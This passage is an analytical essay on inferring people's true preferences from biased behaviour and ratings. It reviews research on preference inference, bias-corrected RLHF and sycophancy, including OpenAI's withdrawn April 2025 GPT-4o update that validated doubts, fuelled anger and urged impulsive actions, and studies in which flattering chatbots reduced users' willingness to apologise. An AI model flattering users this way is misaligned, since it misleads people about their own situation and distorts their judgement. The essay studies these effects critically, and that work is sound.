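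In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks and judged which place the agent preferred. The cafe got 54%, which Evans and colleagues compare with the model's 59%. They report a margin of 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. If each person gave one answer, the usual 95% margin for a sample of 50 would be about 14 points. The comparison is also between a share of answers and a level of confidence. If every judge had been 59% confident in the cafe, all of them would have chosen it. At most, the experiment shows that people don't simply count visits, because a count would have favoured donuts by two to one.

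### Which ranking is the preference

The person choosing between 10 and 15 ranks the 15 higher from a distance and the 10 higher up close, and their behaviour is evidence of both rankings. In the model, the distant ranking is what the person wants, represented by u, and the close-up ranking is a bias due to discounting.

The labels could be reversed. Perhaps people know what they want only when it is in front of them, and underrate pleasures they can't yet feel. Then the person really prefers the 10, and the plan to wait for the 15 is the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that a planner that makes this mistake would produce the same choices.

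Regret supports the usual labelling, since the smoker regrets the cigarettes and people rarely regret having resisted one. But people feel regret after the temptation has passed, so it tends to reflect the distant point of view, and any distortion that distance causes in judgement would affect regret too.

Attempts at self-binding are stronger evidence because they take effort or money. Beth walks further to avoid the donuts, so she acts on her wish for the cafe and doesn't just state it. But people also make sacrifices for what they want when temptation is near. A smoker who throws away a full packet at night and drives out for another in the morning has spent money on both rankings. Alice doesn't foresee the temptation, so she never tries to bind herself and this evidence isn't available for her.

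Agreement among observers is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, given how evenly the judges split when they had to infer the preference from the walks. For the smoker, all three probably support the wish to quit, so it is reasonable to treat that wish as the real preference. The three may conflict for someone who occasionally stops for a donut. Another possible test is to ask which of the two desires the person would rather act on, which relies on what people endorse on reflection.

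Skalse and Abate use a gym example to show how much the choice of labels matters. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, while going home is worth 0. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

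A naive planner buys the membership and goes home without exercising. A sophisticated planner foresees this and never buys it. A planner who sticks to the original plan buys it and exercises. All three have the same rewards. Skalse and Abate point out that once preferences reverse, there is no one clear sense in which one course of action is "better" than another.

### The right bias can still leave the reward open

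Suppose the observer knows that the person at the gym is a naive planner, and also knows k and the amount of random error. The observer still cannot tell what the person wants, because a second set of rewards produces exactly the same behaviour.

| | Wants to be fit | Likes buying memberships |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 0 |
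| Going home | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, buying is worth 1 at the start and exercising is worth −1 at the gym, so the two people have the same probability of making each choice. If we remove the discounting, the person who wants to be fit should exercise, for a total of 13, while the person who likes buying memberships should still go home, for a total of 1. An assistant that corrects for impatience would therefore be right to push the first person to exercise, but wrong to push the second.

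Researchers could tell the two people apart by offering both the benefits without the exercise. But Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. In nearly any environment with a limited number of steps, every reward has a counterpart that leads to the same behaviour but a different best plan under exponential discounting, unless the exponential factor matches the person's discount over the first step. Even unlimited observation in the same environment would not distinguish the two rewards. This seems to me the most serious difficulty for the approach, because it remains even when researchers have named the right bias.

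### Learning the bias from data

Researchers may also name the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline after some late nights. The student underestimated the work. An observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant acting on this might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

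Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator: an optimal one, naive and sophisticated discounters, a short-sighted one, and two that over- or underestimated how predictable the world is, each with and without random error. The demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards. A neural network served as the model of the planner. Each inferred reward was scored by how much an optimal planner would earn by following it, as a share of the maximum possible.

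| How the method handled the planner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learned it from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred 1,000 unknown rewards | 89.5% |
| Started from an optimal planner, then learned planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Assumed mostly rational choices with random error | 79.7% |
| Assumed perfectly optimal choices | 67.0% |
| Learned planner and rewards together with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

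On average, learning beat both fixed assumptions only when it had help from known rewards or from the assumption that people are close to rational. Without either, it recovered almost nothing, even though it predicted behaviour best. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 62% and 64% for the two learning methods that had help. This result illustrates the theorem that good predictions can accompany a completely wrong reward.

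The neural network did worse than an exact planning formula when the demonstrator was optimal. The formula scored 98.1%, while the learned planners scored between 86% and 89%. But the formula scored under 9% when that demonstrator made random errors, so it did better only when its assumption about the demonstrator was correct.

### When a known bias helps

People's lapses can reveal more about what they want than perfect behavior would. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible rewards that differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges much the same way under all four. One who plans only three steps ahead merges normally if speed matters little, but tries to overtake by going off the road if it matters a lot.

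The observer knew how far ahead the driver planned and initially gave each of the four rewards a 25% probability. After watching the far-sighted driver, its average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward) was 1.383, almost the same as without watching. After watching the short-sighted driver, it was 0.690, equivalent to a probability of about 50%. In small random environments, seven of the eight biases tested could also make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality, if the bias had the right strength and the observer knew it.

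The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues assumed that biased agents were mostly rational with random error, the inferred rewards could be worse than the initial guesses. One short-sighted agent went to a nearby reward because it couldn't see a larger one farther away. An observer who assumed the agent saw both would conclude that the nearby reward was almost as good. But observers who knew the type of bias often did better than those who assumed random error, even when they were wrong about how strong the bias was.

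Chan and colleagues simulated people instead of recruiting them because real people show a mixture of biases and nobody has independent access to their rewards. Experimenters who were wrong about how biases affect what people do or say they want would "remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences".

### How wrong the model can be

No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that they can. For any dataset in an environment with continuous actions, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

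The construction is artificial. It makes the person far more likely to take exactly the actions in the dataset and hardly changes the probability of anything else. Hong and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the average difference between the model and the person, so halving that difference halves the limit. The constant c is larger when behaviour distinguishes more sharply between rewards. They also give a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails.

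Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on people. Ten volunteers played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the learner inferred the pad's position from how they flew. The players didn't compensate enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers changed the learner's model of the pilot step by step from a near-expert to an imitation of the volunteers, the error in the inferred position shrank smoothly.

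This is more encouraging than Chan and colleagues' result, but the two are compatible. The limit on the damage is useful mainly when the error is small, and treating a short-sighted agent as mostly rational is a large error. Hong and colleagues also assume that the correct model would identify a single reward, which sets aside the ambiguity in the gym example. In Lunar Lander, the game fixes where the pad is, so everyone can agree that a crash is a mistake.

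### Known rewards as training data

More recent work has made the inference more accurate, mostly in simulation. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip the planner and train a network to predict reward directly from behaviour, using examples in which the reward is known. Their method scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark for every type of demonstrator. In a robotics simulation, it inferred how to pick up and place an object from gestures that only reached towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward.

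The method can handle a demonstrator that reliably reaches for the mirror image of its goal. Its behaviour alone looks the same as that of an accurate demonstrator with the opposite goal, but the training examples distinguish the two because they include the goals. Schwarzer and colleagues used 1,280 tasks, typically with 10,000 labelled states each, and took the labels from the simulator. They describe estimating rewards from human signals as an important open problem. For the smoker, somebody would first have to label enough cigarettes as wanted or unwanted, and the network would learn the labeller's standard. The method also needs people to behave the same way when it is used as they did during training.

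*More Than Irrational* (2025) keeps an explicit planner but treats many apparently irrational actions as the best a person can do with limited memory and mistaken beliefs. In a simulated navigation task, its method estimated how quickly an agent forgets after observing fewer than 100 of its steps. A wrong turn is then weak evidence of what the agent wants, because the agent would have gone the right way if it had remembered the route. This is an easier case than smoking, since hardly anyone would claim that a traveller who forgot the route wanted to get lost.

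Researchers have since applied the idea of a correctable bias to chatbot ratings, based on the same assumption. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) state explicitly that people have "true preferences that may be obscured in their expressed preferences" when a cognitive bias is likely.

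## Correcting people's ratings of chatbot answers: reasoning errors and flattery

Horter and colleagues try to get closer to those true preferences by making the reward model learn less from ratings that probably contain a reasoning error. A second language model, the judge, reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. This can work well when a question has a known answer. Flattery is harder to correct, because people who like it have not obviously made a mistake.

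### The Linda problem

Horter and colleagues illustrate the idea with a puzzle that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Which is more probable?

- A: Linda is a bank teller.
- B: Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

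Most people choose B, but B can't be more probable than A, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. For example, if 5% of women like Linda are bank tellers and 90% of those are active feminists, then A has a probability of 5% and B has a probability of 4.5%.

A rater might object that they took A to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. B could well be more probable on that reading, so even here, whether the rater made an error depends on how they understood the question. But once everyone agrees on what the question means, the answer follows from arithmetic, and a rater who was trying to get it right would have to accept the correction.

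A user who prefers a warm reply to a brisk one can't be corrected in the same way, because they haven't claimed anything that could be disproved by arithmetic. Someone might persuade them that brisk replies are better, but they could also understand every argument and still prefer warmth.

### Giving suspect ratings less weight

Horter and colleagues keep the usual comparison formula but give each rating its own rationality parameter:

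β = logistic(k(θ − D))

D is the judge's estimate of the probability that a bias affected the choice. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around that threshold. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a rating with D = 0.9 gets a β of about 0.02, and one with D = 0.1 gets about 0.98. The main experiment used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, so β drops steeply from 0.95 at D = 0.3 to 0.05 at D = 0.5.

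In training, β acts as each rating's weight. While two answers have equal scores, each rating pushes the scores apart in proportion to its β. Suppose three raters choose B in the Linda problem and one chooses A, and the judge assigns a D of 0.9 to each of the three and 0.1 to the fourth. The three ratings for B have a combined weight of about 0.05, against 0.98 for the rating for A, so A ends up with the higher score.

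No single β shared by all the ratings can produce this result, because changing its value only widens or narrows the gap between the scores, and B stays ahead.

The judge assesses both the question and the answer the rater chose. Someone with statistical training may see the trap in the Linda problem and choose A, and that rating deserves a high weight because the question is hard. When Horter and colleagues let β depend only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, the method did no better than with a fixed β.

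They tested the method on two collections of multiple-choice questions: BRU, with 205 questions about eight biases, and CogBias, with about 29,000 questions about 29 biases. They reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and an answer that fits the bias. They simulated all the raters, who chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. They then trained a reward model on those ratings and trained a small language model to score highly on the reward model.

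On CogBias, the language model then answered 67.6% of the test questions correctly, compared with 42.4% before any of this training and 1.8% after training with β fixed at 1. A quarter of the ratings were correct, but the score with β fixed at 1 was far lower than that because training pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher. The advantage over a fixed β held for other mixtures of ratings.

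| Biased ratings for each correct one | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The BRU test was much smaller, with only 21 questions. The method again did far better than a fixed β (49.2% against 9–10%), but its gain of 8.3 points over the untrained model was not statistically significant. Each question had two options, so 49.2% is also about what random guessing would achieve.

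The method helped much more with biases that the judge could recognise reliably. Horter and colleagues ranked the CogBias biases by how accurately the judge recognised them and by the improvement over a fixed β. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Accuracy rose by more than 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four on which the judge was close to guessing.

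### Where the right answers came from

Horter and colleagues write that their system learned to avoid biases without "privileged information about the bias". They did not train the judge on correct answers, but correct answers entered the experiment in several other places.

The answer keys came first. Horter and colleagues used the BRU key and the bias scores supplied with CogBias to decide which option in each pair was correct, and they used the same information to mark the final model. They also describe choosing k and θ by trying combinations on a validation set, a group of questions held back from training, and keeping the combination that best separated correct choices from biased ones. (For BRU, the appendix instead sets θ to the median of the judge's scores, which requires no labels.)

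On CogBias, the researchers also calibrated the judge with 20 labelled examples of each bias, 580 in total. For some biases the judge tended to mark the wrong answer as the biased one, and the examples showed where to reverse its scores. Without this step, the method would have given most weight to the raters who showed the bias. A small number of labels therefore determined which direction counted as error, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved can't be determined from behaviour alone.

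Using an answer key this way makes sense for reasoning problems, because someone who answers the Linda problem presumably wants to answer it correctly, so the key is a good guide to the answer they wanted to give. Other biases in the collections are less clear-cut. The sunk cost fallacy, for example, is continuing with something because of what you have already spent on it. A person who sits through a dull film because they paid for the ticket may be reasoning badly, or may care about not wasting things. Whoever writes the answer key has to choose one of these descriptions.

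Lowering a rating's weight also doesn't reveal what the rater wanted. Suppose the judge gives a D of 0.9 to the rating from the user who preferred praise for their business plan. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, that rating counts for almost nothing, so the reward model learns almost nothing about that user. Whatever it learns about the plan comes from users who chose the critical reply. This does no harm in the Linda problem, because the right answer is the same for everyone. With the business plan, the other users may simply have different tastes, and the method would present their taste as the first user's underlying preference.

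The method also needs some raters to choose correctly. If all four raters in the earlier example had chosen B, every rating would have counted toward B, however weakly, and B would still have won. This fits the table, where the figure fell from 82.7% to 53.5% as correct ratings became rarer.

The theoretical paper *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows what is needed to learn from ratings without correct labels. It starts from a common model in which a numerical rating is the true reward plus the rater's bias plus random noise. More data can't remove an unknown constant bias, which may reverse the order of two replies. If a critical reply deserves 7 and a flattering one deserves 6, a bias of 2 points towards flattery puts the flattering reply ahead.

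Ji and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that bias can stretch or squeeze the scale but never reverses the true order on average. In their example, a rater reports the square of the true reward, so 0.5 becomes 0.25 and 0.8 becomes 0.64, and the better option still scores higher. They argue that real raters should still identify the best option on average despite their biases. The Linda problem is a counterexample, since most people get the order wrong. For flattery, the assumption would mean that the reply people rate higher on average is always the better one, which is the point in dispute.

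Horter and colleagues ask what it can mean to recover a person's true preference when it differs from the one the person expressed, and they acknowledge that "we run the risk of paternalism when we allow an LLM to determine truth". They defend their approach on the grounds that they reinterpret ratings only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a fair defence for the Linda problem, where probability theory determines the rational choice and the experiments show how often people miss it. Experiments can also show that people reliably prefer flattery, but that doesn't make the preference irrational.

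### Flattery, length and vagueness

Horter and colleagues try to correct human ratings. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, instead use human judgements as the standard for finding errors in models meant to predict those judgements. They tested four reward models trained on the same large preference dataset, and three commercial language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which they asked to pick the better of two answers.

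Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features: flattery, length, lists, jargon and vagueness. In ordinary data these features occur together, and a long answer may also be better informed. To isolate each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add it, then rewrite the result to remove it. This produced two rewritten answers that differed mainly in that feature. For flattery, the questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and one version of the answer agreed with the user more warmly.

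There were 100 pairs for each feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote became the standard. The questions used to test vagueness were about research on language processing, so Bharadwaj and colleagues judged those pairs themselves. They may well be right that specific answers are better, but they had already listed vagueness as a flaw.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. People chose the longer version about 34% of the time, while the reward models chose it about 60%. For jargon, the figures were about 21% and 48%. People and reward models disagreed much less about lists, because both liked them.

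The models probably learned some of these habits from human choices. In a sample of the training data, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it. This slight tendency may exist only because experts use more jargon and also give better answers. A reward model that can't separate jargon from quality may learn to reward jargon itself. When people compared answers that differed in little besides jargon, most preferred plain language. "Distorted" therefore has a clear meaning here, which is that the model departs systematically from what people choose when they can see the feature in isolation.

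Flattery was an exception to this pattern. People chose the flattering version about half the time. The commercial models chose it about 75–85% of the time, which is too often by the human standard, but the reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

The human standard for flattery was also weak. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts 1 for a unanimous vote and two-thirds for a two-to-one vote. Three people voting by coin toss would be unanimous a quarter of the time and score 75% on average. The score for flattery was 74.1%. The majority vote on a given pair may therefore have depended largely on which three people judged it, and a model that disagreed with the majority was not clearly wrong.

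To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the answer annotators rejected, and trained the models on the altered pairs to keep preferring the other answer. Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of large improvements for jargon and vagueness.

For flattery, the correction raised the reward models' disagreement with human judges from 40.6% to 44.4%. This could be chance, since the margin of error runs from 11 points better to 19 points worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rise to overcorrection, because the reward models already favored flattery less than people did. The flattering answer always lost in the new examples, whereas the human judges had preferred it in about half the pairs. The correction therefore applied the researchers' view that flattery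 is a flaw, while the evaluation measured agreement with judges who were divided on it.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update in April 2025, it had to choose between its users' ratings and its own view of flattery, a decision it describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before the launch, its automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users liked the update in a live test. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery.

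OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It finished the release on 25 April, began withdrawing the update three days later, and concluded that launching had been "the wrong call". By its account, the new model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company thought several changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

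The users' ratings accurately recorded what users liked. OpenAI explained that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". Its standard for a correct interpretation was the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages flattery. The expert testers had also worked with this document for a long time, and OpenAI says that their checks involve "judgment and taste". It now promises to block a launch based on the testers' impressions even when users' ratings look good.

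This gives the company's standard priority over the ratings, which may be the right policy, because OpenAI can see what happens across millions of conversations and a user who clicks on a pleasant reply sees only one. But a company that discounts its users' ratings needs a reason to think its own taste is better. The Model Spec records what OpenAI decided but doesn't show that users would agree.

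In its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI also said it planned to let users choose among several default personalities. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, it wrote, "a single default can't capture every preference". This remedy treats the amount of agreement in a reply as a matter of taste. But the same statement called the flattering replies "disingenuous", or dishonest, and letting users choose a flattering personality would not make its replies honest.

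### What flattering answers do to people

If flattery harms the people who like it, that might be a reason to call their liking it a mistake. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for such harm in two experiments with 1,604 people in total, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided the poster was in the wrong. The participants then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable for half of the participants, and as unreasonable and morally unacceptable for the other half.

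| Compared with people who got the disapproving replies | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the replies' quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |

These results show why ratings can train a chatbot to flatter. Whether they also show that people's judgement got worse depends on who was right in each dispute. For the imagined disputes, the standard was the top-voted Reddit comment. Cheng and colleagues note that their human comparison answers, which came from Reddit and advice columnists, probably reflect American norms. They also say they are measuring how common flattery is, without trying to define how a model should ideally behave.

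There was no verdict on who was right in the real conflicts. Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for ambiguous ones and heard only one side of each. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and for them the disapproving model gave the misleading advice. The comparison also can't show how much of a difference in, for example, willingness to apologise came from the flattery and how much from the disapproval, because the comparison group talked to a model instructed to condemn them.

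*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by adding a neutral model, which gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The largest experiment followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a control group had none. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could be harmful, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

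Over the three weeks, people with the flattering model reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. People with the neutral model felt clearly better understood by other people than by the AI. The statistical analysis suggests that the flattering model narrowed this gap, so that its users felt almost equally understood by both. There was no detectable difference in intellectual humility, and the flattering model's effect on emotional well-being was no different from that of the other models.

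A loss of a fifth of a point is small for one person, although Ibrahim and colleagues point out that small effects add up across hundreds of millions of users. But harm alone doesn't show that a preference is mistaken, since people eat rich food and stay up late knowing they will feel worse later. The harm would count more heavily against the ratings if users didn't know about it, and these users had little chance to find out because they experienced only one version and had nothing to compare it with.

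### What the ratings were about

In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to talk briefly with each of the three versions, unlabeled, and choose one to continue with. A majority (54.6%) chose the flattering one. They were more likely than the other participants to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

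These answers suggest that many people knew what they were choosing. Someone who picks a model because it makes them feel understood has not made an error, but a developer would be wrong to record that choice as a vote for better advice. Developers could reduce this problem by asking people separately how useful, accurate and comforting an answer was.

Separate questions would not entirely remove the problem. During the three-week experiment, people also rated their conversations with the flattering model as more helpful, and Cheng and colleagues' participants rated flattering replies higher for quality. Some people may have taken "helpful" to mean comforting, while others may have thought the advice was good.

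There is also evidence that some people misjudged the replies they received. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants described the flattering model as "objective" and "fair" about as often as other participants described the disapproving one that way. Yet each model's verdict was set before the conversation began. Someone who rates such a reply highly because they think it is an independent assessment is making a factual mistake, whatever kind of reply they prefer.

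I find this the most convincing ground for calling a liking for flattery an error. The standard is the rater's own reason for the rating, together with a fact about how the model produced its answer, so nobody has to decide that comfort is a bad thing to want. In the business plan example, the user who took the praise for an honest assessment has a reason to take the rating back, but the user who knew about the costs and wanted encouragement before a difficult meeting does not.

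Researchers could test how common such cases are. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may lose their taste for flattery once they recognize it, as they lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere. After the live experiment, the researchers told every participant that the model's stance had been set in advance. A second rating after this disclosure would show how many people changed their minds. If some kept their high ratings, anyone who still wanted to call their preference distorted would need a standard other than whether it survives disclosure.

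### What raters believe the AI can do

Raters can also be mistaken about what an AI will do with their ratings. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, consider someone rating two clips of a self-driving car. In one clip the car takes a short road along a cliff edge, and in the other it takes a longer road inland. Both trips go well. A rater who thinks the car will always drive perfectly should prefer the short road, while one who expects it to swerve now and then should prefer the long one. Both raters want a quick trip without a crash, and they disagree only about how well the car will drive.

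The usual models of choice leave this out. They assume that people either compare the rewards in the two clips or compare each action with the best one available, assuming perfect driving from then on. Dandekar and colleagues replace perfect driving with the driving that the rater expects. In their formula, the probability of preferring a clip depends on how much better its actions are than the car's average behaviour, with both calculated as if the car will then drive as the rater expects.

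This gives them a standard for beliefs. Ideal beliefs lead raters to give the labels that train the best policy possible with the available clips. Dandekar and colleagues prove that small errors in belief do limited damage in a simple setting with finitely many states and no random error in the ratings. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the exponential discount factor per step. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.5 causes a loss of at most 5.

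They also ran a simulation on a small grid with a cliff, in which the agent took a random action some fraction of the time. The agent usually did best when it learned from the labels of a simulated rater who knew that fraction. When half the actions were random, the agent scored an average of −7.36 with this rater and −8.45 with one who expected no random actions, because the second rater's labels led it to walk too close to the edge. But when 10% of the actions were random, the agent did better with the rater who expected none (3.11) than with the one who knew the correct figure (1.47).

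To test whether real people's beliefs affect their ratings, Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of a car driving safely and others a video of a car drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks and equalized the group sizes, each group had 46 people.

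People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often than people who had seen the safe drive. The effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015). Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis included only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. A crash video might also make people more cautious in general, without changing what they think of this car. Participants' written comments are some evidence against that explanation, because those who had seen the crash described the car's abilities less favourably.

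The same thing could happen with chatbots, although this study did not test it. A user who believes a chatbot has checked the figures in a business plan has good reason to value its approval. If the chatbot has checked nothing, its approval is worth much less. The user might rate the reply lower after learning this, even though they still want the same things from an adviser.

The theory still needs a standard of true preference. It defines the "best policy" as the one that earns the most according to a true reward, which the theory takes as given. Dandekar and colleagues also use the ideal beliefs only as a theoretical reference point. They don't propose calculating them, and note that arriving at them may require perfect knowledge of things like how the AI learns. Some raters may also have no prior preference to express, since people can form preferences while answering a question.

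The practical advice is to show raters what the AI actually does before asking them to rate it. Dandekar and colleagues warn that the same technique can manipulate people. A developer who wanted approval for a risky style of driving could show only the successful trips. They therefore recommend choosing demonstrations that represent the AI's current behaviour, including its failures. An outsider with access to the system could check this by comparing the demonstrations with a random sample of the car's trips, without needing to know how anyone ought to weigh speed against safety.

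## Habermas on who may call another person's consciousness false

Marxist theorists argued about hidden preferences long before reward models existed. They believed many workers misunderstood their own interests, so they had to explain how they could know those interests better than the workers did.

A factory worker in 1900 might think it is fair that the owner keeps the profits, and oppose a strike for shorter hours. A Marxist critic might say that he has false consciousness, meaning that his place in society has given him mistaken beliefs or wants that hide his real interests from him. If the worker disagrees, the critic can reply that someone with false consciousness would not be aware of it, but the worker could say the same about the critic.

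The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) worked on this problem in several books between 1968 and 1981. He came from the same tradition as the critic and still thought that people can be wrong about their own interests, but he concluded that the critic alone can't decide whether they are.

### Three grounds for the charge

In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguishes three reasons for calling someone's consciousness false. A belief may be untrue, it may help keep one group in power over another, or the person may have acquired it in a discreditable way.

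Untruth is the simplest. If the worker opposes the strike because he thinks a shorter day would bankrupt the factory, anyone with access to the accounts can check. A subtler error is to mistake something people made for a fact of nature, as the worker would if he thought a twelve-hour day was as unavoidable as winter. The Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács called this reification, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* traces Habermas's early work to the idea.

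The worker's belief also suits the owner, but that doesn't make it false. A review of Geuss's book in The New York Review of Books points out that beliefs can protect an unjust arrangement just by drawing attention away from it, and suggests that the British monarchy may work this way. Reading about royal weddings could distract the worker from his wages even if everything he read was true.

A belief's origin isn't conclusive evidence of false consciousness either. Suppose a worker went to a school his employer paid for and learned there that strikes are wrong. That is a good reason to check the belief, but a teacher with an interest in the matter can still teach something true. Geuss argues that a belief's origin in one class is at best "a more or less reliable indicator" that the belief presents that class's interest as everyone's.

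According to the review, Habermas offers a stronger version of the argument from origin. The worker assumes he opposes the strike because he has weighed the reasons, but nobody ever let him hear both sides. His first mistake is therefore about how he formed the belief. If he would give up the belief on learning this, it is "reflectively unacceptable" to him.

This version makes the worker's own reaction part of the test, and he might pass it by learning all about the school, reading the strikers' pamphlets and still opposing the strike. The critic also can't use a lack of free debate to distinguish the worker's beliefs from the critic's own, because almost nobody has freely debated the economic system they live in.

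### What the patient contributes

In *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968), Habermas used psychoanalysis as an example of one person correcting another person's view of themselves without simply overruling it.

Habermas concluded that a psychoanalyst's interpretation is valid for the analyst only if the patient eventually recognises himself in it. Suppose a man falls out with every employer he has, always for what seems to him a good reason, and his analyst suggests that he is repeating an old quarrel with his father. The man's first answer is weak evidence, because he may say no to resist a painful truth or yes to be polite. If the suggestion is right, he should later start to remember things he had forgotten, recognise the pattern as his own and find that he can disagree with an employer without a row.

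Most scientists don't work under this condition. A doctor who diagnoses an infection is right or wrong whether or not the patient believes in germs. Sigmund Freud saw psychoanalysis as a strict empirical science of this kind, but Habermas thinks Freud misunderstood his own method. On Habermas's reading, patients are cured through their own reflection, which the analyst guides. He writes that reflection has an "emancipatory power", which people experience when they see how they became who they are.

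The New York Review of Books describes this process in society as having the same stages as a successful psychoanalysis. People first discover that they did not acquire their beliefs about society by weighing reasons. They then understand their situation correctly, and finally they see no good reason to keep accepting the arrangements those beliefs supported. In the factory example, the critic would tell the worker about the school and the newspapers, and the account would count as confirmed if the worker came to see his own past in it.

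The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum attacked the psychoanalytic model in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984). He argued that patients may agree with an analyst because the analyst has talked them into it. A patient may recognise himself in the story about his father, for example, because he has heard it many times. Grünbaum also argued that people have no special insight into the causes of their own behaviour.

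This objection is serious if the patient's agreement is supposed to prove the interpretation. It is less damaging if agreement is only a requirement, so that an interpretation the patient never accepts remains a hypothesis. Even then, Grünbaum's point weakens the requirement, because a poor judge of causes can wrongly reject an interpretation as well as wrongly accept one. The patient has a better claim to authority on whether he wants to go on living as he does once he has heard the explanation.

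### The analyst at the card table

Hans-Georg Gadamer, a philosopher who studied how people interpret texts and each other, objected to the role this model gives the critic. A patient goes to an analyst for help and accepts that the analyst will look for hidden motives. An analyst who did the same to friends during a game would be a spoilsport, and they would stop inviting him. Social critics are like the analyst among friends, because their fellow citizens never asked for treatment and the critics have motives of their own.

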